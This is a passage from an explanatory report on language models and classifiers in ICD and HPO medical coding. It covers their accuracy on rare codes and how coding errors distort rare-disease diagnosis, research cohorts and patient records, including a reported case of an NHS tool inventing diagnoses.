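| Code Like Humans, 70B model | about 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Code Like Humans, 70B model | about 70,000 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Motzfeldt and colleagues' system had a macro-F1 of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the classifier, and they conclude that their system is better on rare codes. This evidence is indirect because macro-F1 also covers common codes. The advantage also appeared only when the system had about 1,000 codes to choose from. With the full code book, the one model they tested fell to 0.14, below the classifier's 0.21 on its longer list, though the classifier had the advantage of training on notes from the same hospital. None of the systems with 1,000 or 6,000 codes got the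 complete list of codes exactly right for more than about 2% of the records.

The system lost the largest share of the right codes in its first step, when it extracted passages. Those passages led to only 62% of the right codes, and the final list contained 47%. It often overlooked abbreviations such as "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke), remarks such as "quit smoking", and drug names that imply a condition.

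### Why rare codes are hard for trained classifiers

A classifier such as PLM-ICD doesn't have to recall how a code is written, but it also fails on rare codes. It learns which words are evidence for a code only from past notes that were assigned that code. If only ten notes out of many thousands have the code, a classifier that always rejects it will almost always be right, so training does little to correct it. The classifier learns nothing about codes that appear in no training notes, and developers usually leave these off the list of codes it can assign.

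Most ICD codes appear rarely or never in the usual training data, which come from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two collections of records from a Boston hospital. MIMIC-IV contains 26,096 different ICD-10 codes, and over 70% of them occur fewer than ten times, according to *Enhancing Rare Codes via Probability-Biased Directed Graph Attention for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (2025). At least 48,000 of the 74,879 billable codes in the current ICD-10-CM therefore never occur in MIMIC-IV.

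Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026), in *CoLa-ICD*, grouped the MIMIC-IV codes by how often they occur in the training data and calculated a micro-F1 for each group. PLM-CA is a classifier that learns only from the notes, while their own system, CoLa-ICD, also uses outside medical knowledge.

| Occurrences in training data | Number of codes | PLM-CA | CoLa-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 480 | 0.598 | 0.659 |
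| 101–500 | 1,067 | 0.425 | 0.498 |
| 51–100 | 960 | 0.273 | 0.426 |
| 11–50 | 3,906 | 0.153 | 0.359 |
| 1–10 | 19,532 | 0.023 | 0.204 |

The rarest group holds three quarters of the codes, and PLM-CA got almost none of them right. CoLa-ICD adds synonyms from a medical vocabulary, plus abbreviations and everyday phrases that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for each code. This helps because doctors seldom use ICD's wording. For example, they may write "former smoker" instead of "History of tobacco use". A classifier can learn such variants from examples for common codes, but someone has to supply them for rare ones. CoLa-ICD also learns which codes tend to occur together. Even so, its F1 on the rarest codes is less than a third of its F1 on the most common.

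A bigger model does not solve the problem by itself. Motzfeldt and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III. Its micro-F1 was 0.40 when it generated the codes as text. When they replaced the text generation stage with PLM-ICD's method of scoring every code, micro-F1 rose to 0.71, matching the much smaller PLM-ICD. They did not test this on rare codes.

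### Language models on rare codes

Language models have an advantage here because they can use a code's description even when no hospital note in the training data contains that code. In *Surpassing GPT-4 Medical Coding with a Two-Stage Approach* (2023), a system built on a language model reached a micro-F1 of 0.302 on a set of rare MIMIC-III codes, compared with 0.173 for the best classifier.

Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, made the most direct recent comparison. They chose 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries so that rare, uncommon and common codes were all well represented. They compared PLM-ICD with the four-step workflow of Motzfeldt and colleagues and with a freer set-up, in which the model decides when to search the index, open the tabular list or read the rules. The freer set-up rejects any code that the model has not found in a search.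 The table gives micro-F1 by how often a code occurs in PLM-ICD's training data.

| System | Rare (0–100) | Uncommon (101–1,000) | Common (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| Four-step workflow, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| Four-step workflow, GPT-5.2 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.436 |
| Free search, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Free search, GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 |
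| No tools, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 |

The classifier scored highest on common codes, but on rare codes it scored lower than every language model with tools in this table. Tools roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score on rare codes but added only 0.08 on common ones, which fits the finding that models have memorised common codes better. The score of 0.560 is by far the highest for rare codes, but it depended on the model as well as the workflow. With GPT-5.2, the same workflow did about as well as free search.

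"Rare" here means rare in one hospital's records. A code that is rare there may still appear on many web pages, so these figures do not measure how well language models handle codes that are rare in their training data.

The models had difficulty rejecting wrong codes as well as finding the right ones. In the free set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 came across about 67,000 candidate codes during the test and submitted 2.8% of them, and 56% of those it submitted were right. Across the models, 74% to 95% of the wrong codes they submitted were ones they had already looked up in the tabular list.

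Yock and colleagues also gave the language models PLM-ICD's predictions as an extra tool. This helped GPT-5.2 on rare codes, because it had been searching too little on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 got worse. It made 31% fewer index searches and instead checked PLM-ICD's suggestions, which were weakest for rare codes.

### Injuries and their companion codes

Some codes are difficult to assign because they come in sets. The man in the worked example needs one code for the broken wrist, another for the fall and a third for the location, a kitchen. Yock and colleagues tested this on 153 discharge summaries with 480 codes for injuries, poisonings and external causes.

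| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| Four-step workflow, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Free search, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |
| No tools, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | 0.249 | 0.050 |

The workflow that did best on rare codes overall failed almost completely here. It runs its steps in a fixed order, so it cannot go back to the index when one code turns out to require another. Its search also seems poor for these chapters. Motzfeldt and colleagues had already found that it often missed the right index terms for injuries and external causes, even when they gave it the passages human experts had marked.

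Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on the common codes, finding only 2% to 3% of them, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Codes for the place of an accident are common in hospital records because coding rules require them, but doctors seldom emphasise the place in their notes. The model may know the code for a kitchen but fail to assign it.

Search tools helped, but 66% of the missed injury codes, 83% of the missed place codes and 86% of the missed codes for how an injury happened had still never come up in a search. Forgotten companion codes were a large part of the problem in this test, while wrong seventh characters, such as the D in S52.532D, accounted for at most 3% of the misses. The test had few notes and covered only two chapters of ICD, so results may differ for other chapters with complicated rules.

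### Fine-tuning, stored lessons and selective use

Another approach is to train a language model specifically for coding, as Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) did with Llama 3 70B in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*. To protect patients' privacy, they trained and tested it on synthetic notes. A language model wrote each note around a chosen set of ICD codes, and an automated process then labelled the note with codes.

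Before training, the model's F1 for exact ICD-10-CM codes was 0.18. Afterwards it depended on how much detail the researchers required:

- the right broad category: 0.864
- the exact code: 0.704
- the exact code and the right passage as evidence: 0.629

The model scored much lower when clinical experts checked the labels. They reviewed the automatic labels on 100 of the synthetic notes and rejected those they thought wrong. Against the remaining labels, the model's F1 for exact codes was 0.44, with a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.32. The experts could only reject labels, not add missing ones, so some of the model's extra codes may have been right. But the model had probably learned to reproduce the labelling process, including its mistakes, so the 0.704 mainly measures how well it imitates its training labels. Real notes are also likely to be harder than synthetic ones.

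Cook and colleagues plot each category's score against its frequency in the training data, but they give no F1 for rare codes and leave out categories with fewer than ten test cases. Common categories consistently scored well, while scores for less common ones varied widely. Cook and colleagues attribute the remaining errors more to unclear documentation than to a lack of examples, but the plot cannot show whether this is right because it omits the rarest categories.

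In *LearnActCoder*, Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and gave it notes on past mistakes. One copy of GPT-5 proposes codes and another, the judge, reviews them, with a lookup table to confirm that each code exists. After the system coded 25 records, a model compared the system's codes with the hospital's and wrote down lessons. Lessons about missed codes went to the copy that proposes codes, and those about wrong codes went to the judge. The table shows the results for ICD-10 on 250 other MIMIC-IV records.

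| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one request | 44.8% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| With a judge | 36.1% | 48.0% | 39.8% |
| With a judge and stored lessons | 40.3% | 44.8% | 40.8% |

The lessons made the system more cautious, but none of the differences in F1 was statistically significant. A single request did as well as the full system. In a larger test without the lessons, 99.86% of the system's ICD-10 codes existed, but F1 was 41%, so almost all of its wrong codes were real ones. Ghaffari and colleagues do not report accuracy on rare codes.

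A third approach uses the language model only for difficult cases. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026) had a trained classifier list its ten best codes. A second program then predicted whether a language model, Qwen3.5-122B, would improve on the classifier's choice. They tested the system on 1,511 short diagnoses in Russian.

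| Method | Accuracy | Cases sent to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 74.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 choosing from the classifier's list | 80.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the list | 81.0% | 100% |
| Selective system | 83.2% | 32% |

The selective system got about 33 more diagnoses right than GPT-5.6 Sol, with a third as many requests to a language model. The lead is modest, but making fewer requests would matter to a hospital that codes millions of diagnoses. The task was much easier than coding a whole record, because each phrase had one answer and only the first three characters of the code counted. In the worked example, S52 would have counted as correct for the wrist fracture.

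The classifier's list contained the right code for 93% of the phrases. Kopanichuk and colleagues show results for rare groups of codes only in graphs, which group codes by first letter. Rare letters had lower recall, and the classifier often replaced them with frequent ones. The researchers left out letters with fewer than four examples, including most of those for external causes.

### How accurate are professional coders?

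Cook and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the accuracy of human coders ranged from about 50% to nearly 100%, with a median near 80%. That median can't be compared directly with GPT-5's F1 of 41%, because the studies used different records and measures. Given this range, "as good as a human coder" could mean an accuracy of about 50% or nearly 100%.

Reported agreement between coders can be much higher than this. For hospital stays in the MDACE charts, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But this was measured after adjudication, when the annotators had already settled their differences. It shows that people can reach a shared answer, but not how often two coders working alone would choose the same codes.

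Human errors also affect models' scores, because most studies treat the hospital's codes as the right answers. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) reports signs that coders had left out some common conditions in MIMIC-III, with under-coding of up to 35% for some codes. A model that correctly reports such a condition loses points for it. Models can also lose points for missing codes that the text they were given doesn't support, because hospital coders see the whole chart, while a model in these tests is often given only the discharge summary. In the study by Ghaffari and colleagues, GPT-5 missed 551 codes in the 25 records it learned from. In the analysis that followed, a model classified 243 of them (44%) as having no clear support in the summary, but no professional coder checked that classification.

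Flawed reference codes probably do not explain most of the errors, though, because the best systems still score only about 0.5 on MDACE, where every code has a supporting passage.

Given results like these, Motzfeldt and colleagues recommend that models assist coders instead of replacing them. Whether that saves time depends on the kind of errors a system makes. At the precision and recall Ghaffari and colleagues measured, their system would suggest about 11 codes for a record with ten correct ones. Four or five of the suggestions would be right, and the coder would have to find the other five or six correct codes in the record. The fine-tuned Llama model would find eight or nine of the ten, but the coder would have to pick them out of about 27 suggestions. The system of Ghaffari and colleagues took about four minutes per record, compared with the 30 minutes a coder needs, but that excludes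 the coder's checking time.

Measuring the benefit requires observing coders at work, and there is little evidence of this kind. Cook and colleagues cite an early pilot in which an ICD-10 assistant with retrieval helped coders find the right index terms and work more efficiently, although its results varied with the style of the notes. They give no figures for speed or accuracy, and they did not time coders in their own study.

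Coders may also trust the suggestions too much. In the test by Zhong and colleagues, doctors did worse with GPT-4o's suggestions than without them when it had missed a patient's extra fingers or toes. Coders could similarly miss a companion code that the suggestions leave out, since nothing on the screen would remind them of it. A useful trial would have the same coders work with and without suggestions, and would include some suggestions that are wrong or incomplete. It would also report rare codes separately, because a coder who sees a plausible common code may stop looking for the rare one.

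## What wrong codes do to rare-disease diagnosis and research data

Sequencing a patient's genes often turns up tens or hundreds of variants that software predicts to be harmful, and usually only one or two of them cause the disease. To find these, laboratories compare the patient's features, coded in HPO, with those of known genetic diseases. Exomiser, a widely used open-source program, scores each gene for how damaging its variants look and how well the patient's features match those linked to the gene, then combines the two scores. According to *Phenotype-aware prioritisation of rare Mendelian disease variants*, Exomiser can also use data from mice, zebrafish and the genes of interacting proteins. Another program, LIRICAL, estimates the probability of each disease.

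HPO terms can greatly improve the ranking of candidate variants. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* tested Exomiser on 134 patients with inherited retinal disease, and the program ranked the right variant first in 74% of cases with HPO terms and 3% without them. *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization* tested a newer program, DiagAI, on 196 patients, and it ranked the right variant first in 74% of cases with the terms and 42% without them. Wrong terms can be worse than none, because they can point to another disease.

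### Information content

Ranking software gives more weight to features that few diseases share. The usual measure is a term's *information content*:

IC(t) = −log₂(n / N)

N is the number of diseases in the database, and n is the number whose profile contains the term t or any narrower term. Annotation counts usually leave out the narrower terms. Information content rises by one bit each time the number of diseases with the term halves. It is about 11.3 bits for a term found in 5 of 12,655 diseases, and 3.3 bits for a term found in a tenth of them.

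Masino, Dechene and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical phenotype-based gene prioritization*, describe a simple way to turn this into a ranking. The similarity of two terms is the information content of the most informative ancestor they share. For "Intellectual disability" and "Specific learning disability", for example, that ancestor is "Cognitive impairment". The program finds the best match in a gene's profile for each of the patient's terms, then averages these matches to get the gene's score. (Masino and colleagues count genes instead of diseases, but the principle is the same.)

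An invented case shows what one wrong code can do. A patient has four features, each of which matches the right disease at 5 bits and a wrong disease at 3 bits, so the average scores are 5 and 3. A model then miscodes one feature as a rare term that belongs to the wrong disease and is worth 11.3 bits. The best match for this term in the right disease's profile is worth 1 bit.

- right disease: (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 4.0
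- wrong disease: (3 + 3 + 3 + 11.3) / 4 ≈ 5.1

The wrong disease now ranks higher, although three of the four codes are correct. A false match on a term that a tenth of diseases share would have given it only about 3.1.

### Likelihood ratios

LIRICAL treats each feature as a diagnostic test. Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*, define the likelihood ratio of a feature h for a disease D as

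LR = P(h | D) / P(h | not D)

The numerator of the likelihood ratio is the share of patients with the disease who have the feature. If HPO gives no figure, LIRICAL uses 100%. The denominator is roughly the average frequency of the feature across all the diseases in the database. If five of 12,655 diseases have a feature, and every patient with those diseases has it, the ratio for each disease is about 2,531. The base-2 logarithm of 2,531 is 11.3, which is also the feature's information content, so the two measures are equivalent in this simple case.

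The program multiplies the ratios of all the patient's features, then combines the result with the probability p that the patient had the disease before the test:

P(D | features) = p × LR / (1 − p + p × LR)

By default, every disease starts with the same probability, p. Beckwith, Danis and colleagues (2024) used 8,297 diseases in *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization*, so p is about 0.012%.

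LIRICAL's documentation gives examples of how the program scores different kinds of match. The examples come from several diseases, so only the rough sizes of the scores are comparable.

| Patient's term compared with the disease profile | Example of a patient's term | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same term | Specific learning disability | 152.9 |
| One step narrower than a term in the profile | Macular degeneration | 32.6 |
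| Broader than a term in the profile | Brachydactyly (short fingers or toes) | 29.8 |
| Distant relative | Macular degeneration | 0.127 |
| Unrelated to anything in the profile | Specific learning disability | 0.01 |
| Feature that the disease is known not to cause | Ectopia lentis (a displaced lens) | 0.001 |

If a model replaces a code whose likelihood ratio is 152.9 with one unrelated to the disease, the odds of that disease fall by a factor of about 15,000. They usually fall much less if the replacement is a broader term.

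DNA data provide some protection against false matches. By default, LIRICAL drops any disease whose known gene has no suspicious variant in the patient. A false match on a term that only five diseases share will therefore often promote none of them, because the patient is unlikely to have a suspicious variant in any of the five genes. A false match on a more common term carries less weight but affects more candidates. This protection is absent when a doctor ranks diseases from features alone.

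### Unused terms

A program can still use a term that appears in no disease profile, because it can match the term's broader relatives. If such an unused term has one parent and no narrower terms, every match with a disease goes through that parent or a broader term. Under the formula of Masino and colleagues, the unused term and its parent therefore have exactly the same similarity to every disease. For example, if no profile contained "Carotid sinus syncope", a kind of fainting, coding the patient with the broader term "Syncope" instead would leave the ranking unchanged.

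If the model omits the feature altogether, the ranking loses only what the parent would have contributed, perhaps 3 bits for a common parent. In LIRICAL, the omission may even help. A correctly coded feature counts against the right disease if the profile contains nothing similar, whether or not patients with the disease really have it. (Robinson and colleagues do not explain how LIRICAL calculates the background frequency of a term that no disease has, so its exact score for such a term is uncertain.)

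The larger danger to today's ranking is that the model replaces the unused term with a used one, which may well happen when it recalls codes from memory. The patient's record then contains false evidence, possibly carrying 11 bits of information, instead of a term that carries no more than its parent.

Losing an unused term could matter more later. Suppose researchers describe a new disease and HPO's curators assign the term to that disease alone. Among about 8,300 diseases, the term now has an information content of 13 bits, the highest possible. If a laboratory reanalyses an old case, the patient will match the new disease strongly if their record contains the exact code, but may not if it contains only the parent term.

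This argument follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have measured how many diagnoses depend on it. *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* offers some indirect support, reporting that adding terms and annotations improved LIRICAL's matching for that group of diseases. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (2026) describes a method that removes one branch of a patient's HPO terms at a time and reruns the ranking. Researchers could adapt it to test the argument directly by removing terms that were unused when the patient was first coded and have since been linked to a disease.

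### Simulated errors

Masino and colleagues simulated 100 patients for each of 33 diseases, choosing each patient's HPO terms according to how often they occur in that disease. They then added two kinds of error. For *noise*, they added terms unrelated to the disease, half as many as the patient had correct terms. For *imprecision*, they replaced every correct term with a broader one, chosen at random from its ancestors. The program ranked the causative gene among 2,488 genes without using DNA data.

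| Patient's terms | Causative gene ranked first | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92% | 1 |
| With noise | 80.6% | 1 |
| With imprecision | 20% | 12 |
| With both | 4% | 60 |

Imprecision did far more damage than noise. Random extra terms suggest many different genes, so they seldom favour one wrong gene, and the correct terms are still there. Imprecision removes the specific terms that distinguish the right gene from the rest. But the test of imprecision was severe, because it replaced every term with a random ancestor, which can be as vague as "Abnormality of the eye".

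Robinson and colleagues tested milder errors on 384 published cases, to which they added simulated DNA data. They added two random terms to each case and replaced every original term with the term two levels above it in the HPO hierarchy, which might turn "Zonular cataract" into "Abnormality of the lens". LIRICAL's average probability for the right diagnosis fell from 67.4% to 50.3%. The DNA data could compensate for vague codes but not for codes that were all wrong. When the researchers replaced every HPO term at random, the average fell to 2.9%, lower than the 29.4% that remained when they kept the terms and removed the disease-causing variants.

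Language models make both kinds of error, unrelated terms and near misses. When a model recalls a code from memory and gets the number wrong, it can produce an unrelated term, which resembles noise. When it picks from a list, it more often chooses a relative of the right term, as RAG-HPO did. *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (2026) found a similar pattern in missed terms. Only 3% of the missed terms were features that the notes documented clearly and the model overlooked. Most were features that doctors had described indirectly, such as "both feet appear to be small" for "Short foot", and in several cases the model gave a related or broader term.

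However, both simulations left out two errors that language models are likely to make. One is choosing a sibling term, such as fusion of the wrong pair of fingers, which loses the right detail and adds a false one. The other is making a consistent set of errors after misreading the diagnosis. For example, if a note mentions a disease that the doctor has ruled out, a model might code several of that disease's typical features. These would all support the same wrong disease, so they would probably do more harm than the same number of random terms.

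Errors in recording absent features can also distort a diagnosis. Robinson and colleagues tested LIRICAL on ten cases in which the absence of a feature helped to separate two diseases. When they left out the absent feature, LIRICAL's average probability for the right diagnosis fell from 98.9% to 72.6%, and its average rank went from 1 to 1.3. Reporting the absent feature as present causes a larger error. For a disease that HPO explicitly lists as lacking the feature, LIRICAL multiplies the odds by 1,000 when the patient lacks it too and divides them by 1,000 when the patient has it, so the mistake changes the odds by a factor of a million. This affects few diseases, because HPO had only 921 such entries in September 2019.

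### Errors in real patients' codes

*A data-driven architecture using natural language processing to improve phenotyping efficiency* (Parikh, Genetti and colleagues, 2021) compared how automatic and manual coding affected gene ranking for patients at Boston Children's Hospital who already had a genetic diagnosis. A commercial program that predates today's language models extracted HPO terms from their records. Two trained curators who did not know the diagnoses also coded the records by hand. Exomiser then ranked the genes using each set of terms. The table covers the 45 patients for whom Exomiser reported the causative variant at all.

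| Causative gene ranked in | Terms chosen by curators | Terms extracted by software |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Top 10 | 73.3% | 51.1% |
| Top 20 | 82.2% | 68.9% |

The harm to ranking in these real cases is documented, but wrong codes caused only part of it. The software extracted a median of 340 terms per patient, compared with 15 for the curators. Parikh and colleagues estimated from six records that 21% of the extracted terms were false. Many of these came from lists of diseases the doctor was only considering, and some came from people's names. Most of the other terms were presumably true but irrelevant, such as a single fever, and the curators had deliberately left such terms out. A model could therefore code every phrase correctly and still give Exomiser a poor list of terms.

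Filters recovered much of the loss. They kept terms that occurred often in the record, were specific, and belonged to the parts of HPO that appeared most in it. In 12 later patients, the filtered list was an adequate substitute for the curators' list in 92% of cases. However, a filter based on frequency could discard a rare, informative feature that a doctor recorded only once.

Human review is another remedy. *Pheno+* (Lebleu, Cooperstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that suggests HPO terms from selected notes and lets a doctor correct them. In a test on eight newborns, the doctor removed an average of 21.9 suggestions per case, and the whole process took 10.5 minutes instead of 31.1. In a separate group of 17 newborns with known diagnoses, Exomiser ranked the causative gene first in all 17 when given the reviewed terms and in 11 when given no terms. But Lebleu and colleagues did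 not run Exomiser on the unreviewed suggestions, so we can't tell how much the doctor's corrections contributed. The tool's suggestions also came from ClinPhen, an older extraction tool, not a large language model.

The settings of Exomiser, a program that ranks genetic variants, can matter as much as the codes it receives. Cooperstein, Marwaha and colleagues (2025), in *An optimized variant prioritization process for rare disease diagnostics*, adjusted these settings on data from 386 diagnosed patients. For genome sequencing, the share of diagnostic variants in protein-coding regions that ranked in the top ten rose from 49.7% to 85.5%. If a laboratory's rankings get worse after it adopts a new coding tool, the codes may therefore not be the only problem.

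None of these studies traces a missed or wrong diagnosis to a language model's code. The concern that such a code could cause one is an inference from how the ranking works and from the simulations. In practice, a specialist reviews the leading candidates and may notice that a feature does not fit the patient.

### Cohorts for rare diseases

Researchers often find patients for a study by searching records for a code. When a disease is rare, even a very low false-positive rate can fill the cohort with people who do not have it.

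Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people in a population of one million. A coding system finds 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and wrongly gives the code to 0.1% of those who do not.

- People with the disease: 100, of whom 90 get the code
- People without the disease: 999,900, of whom about 1,000 get the code
- People in the cohort: about 1,090
- Share of the cohort with the disease: 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%

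The coding system classifies 99.9% of the population correctly, yet more than nine in ten people in the cohort do not have the disease. If the disease affected 1 in 100 people, about 90% of the cohort produced by the same system would have it. To reach 90% in the rare-disease cohort, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because it would add only ten people with the disease.

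The same arithmetic applies to a study that looks for genetic causes. Suppose 20% of people with the disease carry a certain variant, compared with 1% of everyone else. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of carrying the variant in the two groups, is about 25. In the contaminated cohort, only about 2.6% carry the variant, and the odds ratio falls to about 2.6. A small study might miss an association that weak.

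This calculation assumes that the errors are random, so that the people wrongly given the code resemble the rest of the population. Random errors usually weaken an association, which a larger study can partly offset. If the errors are systematic, a larger study only makes the biased result look more certain. Suppose all 1,000 false cases have another inherited disease that the model confuses with the first, and half of them carry a variant that causes that other disease. About 46% of the cohort would then carry the variant, and researchers might conclude that it causes the disease they meant to study.

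Language models can easily make systematic errors, because the same model tends to misread an abbreviation the same way in every note. If one hospital uses a model and another uses human coders, a difference in coding may look like a difference between their patients. If a hospital changes models during a study, a disease may suddenly appear to become more common. If a model often replaces rare features with broader or more common ones, the common features will seem to occur in more patients than they do, and the rare ones may disappear from the data.

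These effects on cohorts and genetic associations are inferred. To measure them, researchers could have experts and a language model code the same patients, run the same association study on both sets of codes, and compare the results.

### Mapping to a common data model

Hospitals store data in different formats, so researchers who want to combine the data often convert it to a common model. One of the best known is OMOP, which gives each clinical concept a standard identifier. A study can then run the same query at every hospital.

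In *A Configuration-Only, Sharable Pipeline for Stable Zero-Shot CDM Grounding of NLP Targets*, Kennedy, Houghtaling and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small model that runs on a good laptop, on this conversion. The model extracted the wording, and software looked up the matching OMOP concept. On synthetic notes written by GPT-4.1, 72% of the results had exactly the expected code. The figure rose to 96% when the researchers also accepted broader codes and compatible narrower ones.

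Whether a close match is good enough depends on the study. If a patient with Crohn's disease gets the broader code for inflammatory bowel disease, a study of inflammatory bowel disease will still include them, but a study of Crohn's disease will miss them. The 96% figure is therefore a fair guide for studies of broad conditions but too high for studies of specific ones.

Kennedy and colleagues also tested the system on 676 real labels from two radiotherapy centres. Staff had typed these into a field limited to 20 characters, which led to entries such as "ph1 prostate". The system gave the right concept for 85% of the labels, a wrong or misleading one for 5%, and none for another 5% that should have had one. When the researchers weighted each label by how often it occurred in treatment records, 90% were right and 3% were wrong. Common labels were easier, as in the tests of HPO recall.

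Usagi, an established string-matching tool, gave a wrong concept for 21% of the labels and 24% of the records. It mapped "right pelvis" to the right renal pelvis, which is part of the kidney. Mistakes like this are systematic, because every record with that label gets the same wrong body part. They are also easy to correct once someone notices them, since changing one mapping entry corrects every record that depends on it. The study measured the accuracy of the mappings but did not test whether the errors changed the results of any medical research.

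### Using models to fill in missing annotations

Language models can also help fill gaps in HPO itself. This would benefit patients whose features are missing from disease profiles and could bring some unused terms into use.

Murphy and colleagues used GPT-4 to add severity information to 17,502 HPO terms. They asked it whether the phenotype each term describes never, rarely, often or always directly causes problems such as death, intellectual disability or impaired mobility. The queries cost $296.27 in total. The terms must have included thousands of unused ones, which human curators would have had little reason to annotate.

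To check the answers, the researchers chose parts of HPO where the right answer should be obvious. For example, every term below "Intellectual disability" should often or always cause intellectual disability. GPT-4 gave the expected answer for an average of 97% of such terms, ranging from 89% to 100% across problems. Some of the questions were trivial, and the test for blindness used only one term. But GPT-4 also correctly linked "Molar tooth sign on MRI" to intellectual disability. The researchers at first took this answer for an error about teeth, but the term describes a brain malformation that looks like a molar on a scan.

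The 97% measures recall, so it does not account for problems that GPT-4 reported wrongly. A model that answered "always" to every question would have scored 100%. GPT-4 did not do that, since it answered "never" for more than half of the terms on several problems, including cancer and blindness, but nobody counted its false positives and no human experts checked its answers. Its answers also varied when the researchers repeated the questions for 793 terms. It gave exactly the same answer about whether a feature is present at birth only 57% of the time. It said once that acute leukaemia often impairs mobility and once that it rarely does.

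These ratings describe features without linking them to diseases, so they leave the annotation counts unchanged. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* does link features to diseases. Its researchers asked six language models to list the features of 10,892 diseases in Orphanet, then converted the answers to HPO terms and compared them with the existing annotations. A link missing from HPO could be real or invented, so the researchers searched PubMed abstracts for evidence of the new links. They also tested how well LIRICAL ranked candidate diseases for real cases when it used each model's annotations as its reference data.

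A false annotation can do more damage than a wrong code in one patient's record, because it affects every patient with that feature. The danger is greatest for terms not yet used to annotate any disease. Suppose a model wrongly links such a term to one disease and gives no frequency. LIRICAL will treat the feature as present in every patient with the disease and in almost nobody else. With 8,297 diseases, the likelihood ratio is about 8,297, which raises the estimated probability of the disease from 0.012% to about 50% for a patient with this feature alone. Few specialists are likely to notice the mistake, since nobody had linked the term to a disease before.

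False annotations can also weaken genuine evidence. If a model wrongly adds a feature to 45 disease profiles, so that 50 list it instead of 5, the feature's information content falls from 11.3 to 8.0 bits, and patients who have one of the original five diseases become harder to identify.

Such errors could spread to other research. Developers use HPO's annotations to train new models, build test sets and rate diseases. If a model's false link becomes part of the reference data, a later model that repeats it will be marked correct. This is a prediction, not a documented case, but circular evidence is already a recognised problem in testing diagnostic programs. Curators take annotations from published case reports, and researchers often use the same reports as test cases. A program may then do well because the disease profile already includes the patient's features.

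*Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) shows how to control for this. The researchers took 2,227 cases from 364 publications. Before ranking the possible diagnoses for a case, they removed every link between a disease and a feature that rested only on the publication the case came from. They could do this because HPO's annotation file records the publications that support each link (*One Score, Two Decisions*, 2026). Curators could label model-written annotations in the same way. A laboratory could then rank a patient's possible diagnoses with and without those annotations, and check the original evidence whenever the leading diagnosis changed.

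## What wrong codes do to patient records, payment and health statistics

A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening because of a false entry in his patient record, Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. Annie, an AI tool that suggests codes and summaries for documents arriving at doctors' practices, had produced the entry around the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis. The entry omitted the tonsillitis and listed type 2 diabetes, probable angina and several drugs with their doses. It also gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

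A member of staff had to review the entry before filing it. According to an NHS representative, this person spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. A nurse questioned the diagnosis when the man came in for a routine blood test the day after he opened the letter. Nolan does not report any wrong treatment. This seems to be the only published case that traces a generative tool's false diagnosis so far into a patient's care, although the link between the entry and the letter is inferred.

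### One wrong code, step by step

Suppose a model at an American hospital reads an ordinary haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c, a mistake that Yuan and colleagues observed. It then assigns the patient the code E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications.

| Where the code goes | What happens there | Who could notice | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft note and code list | The diagnosis awaits approval | The doctor who signs the note; the coder | Yes, by deleting it |
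| Problem list (the patient's lasting conditions) | Later doctors take it for an established diagnosis | The patient; a nurse or new doctor | Yes, but copies in letters and other hospitals' records remain |
| Automatic alerts | Software prompts staff to order eye checks and blood tests | A patient who gets a puzzling invitation | Yes for future alerts, once someone corrects the list |
| Insurance claim | The insurer records diabetes | An auditor who reads the chart | Yes, with a corrected claim and any repayment |
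| Risk score | The patient appears costlier to insure | An auditor who reads the chart | Yes, by withdrawing the diagnosis and repaying |
| National statistics | The count of diabetes rises by one | Almost nobody | Rarely, after publication |

Each step makes a new copy of the code, so correcting the first entry doesn't correct the rest. Elizabeth Deveny, who heads the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, told ABC News that patients struggle to find where an error started and then to get the record changed. (The forum user sem reposted the report.)

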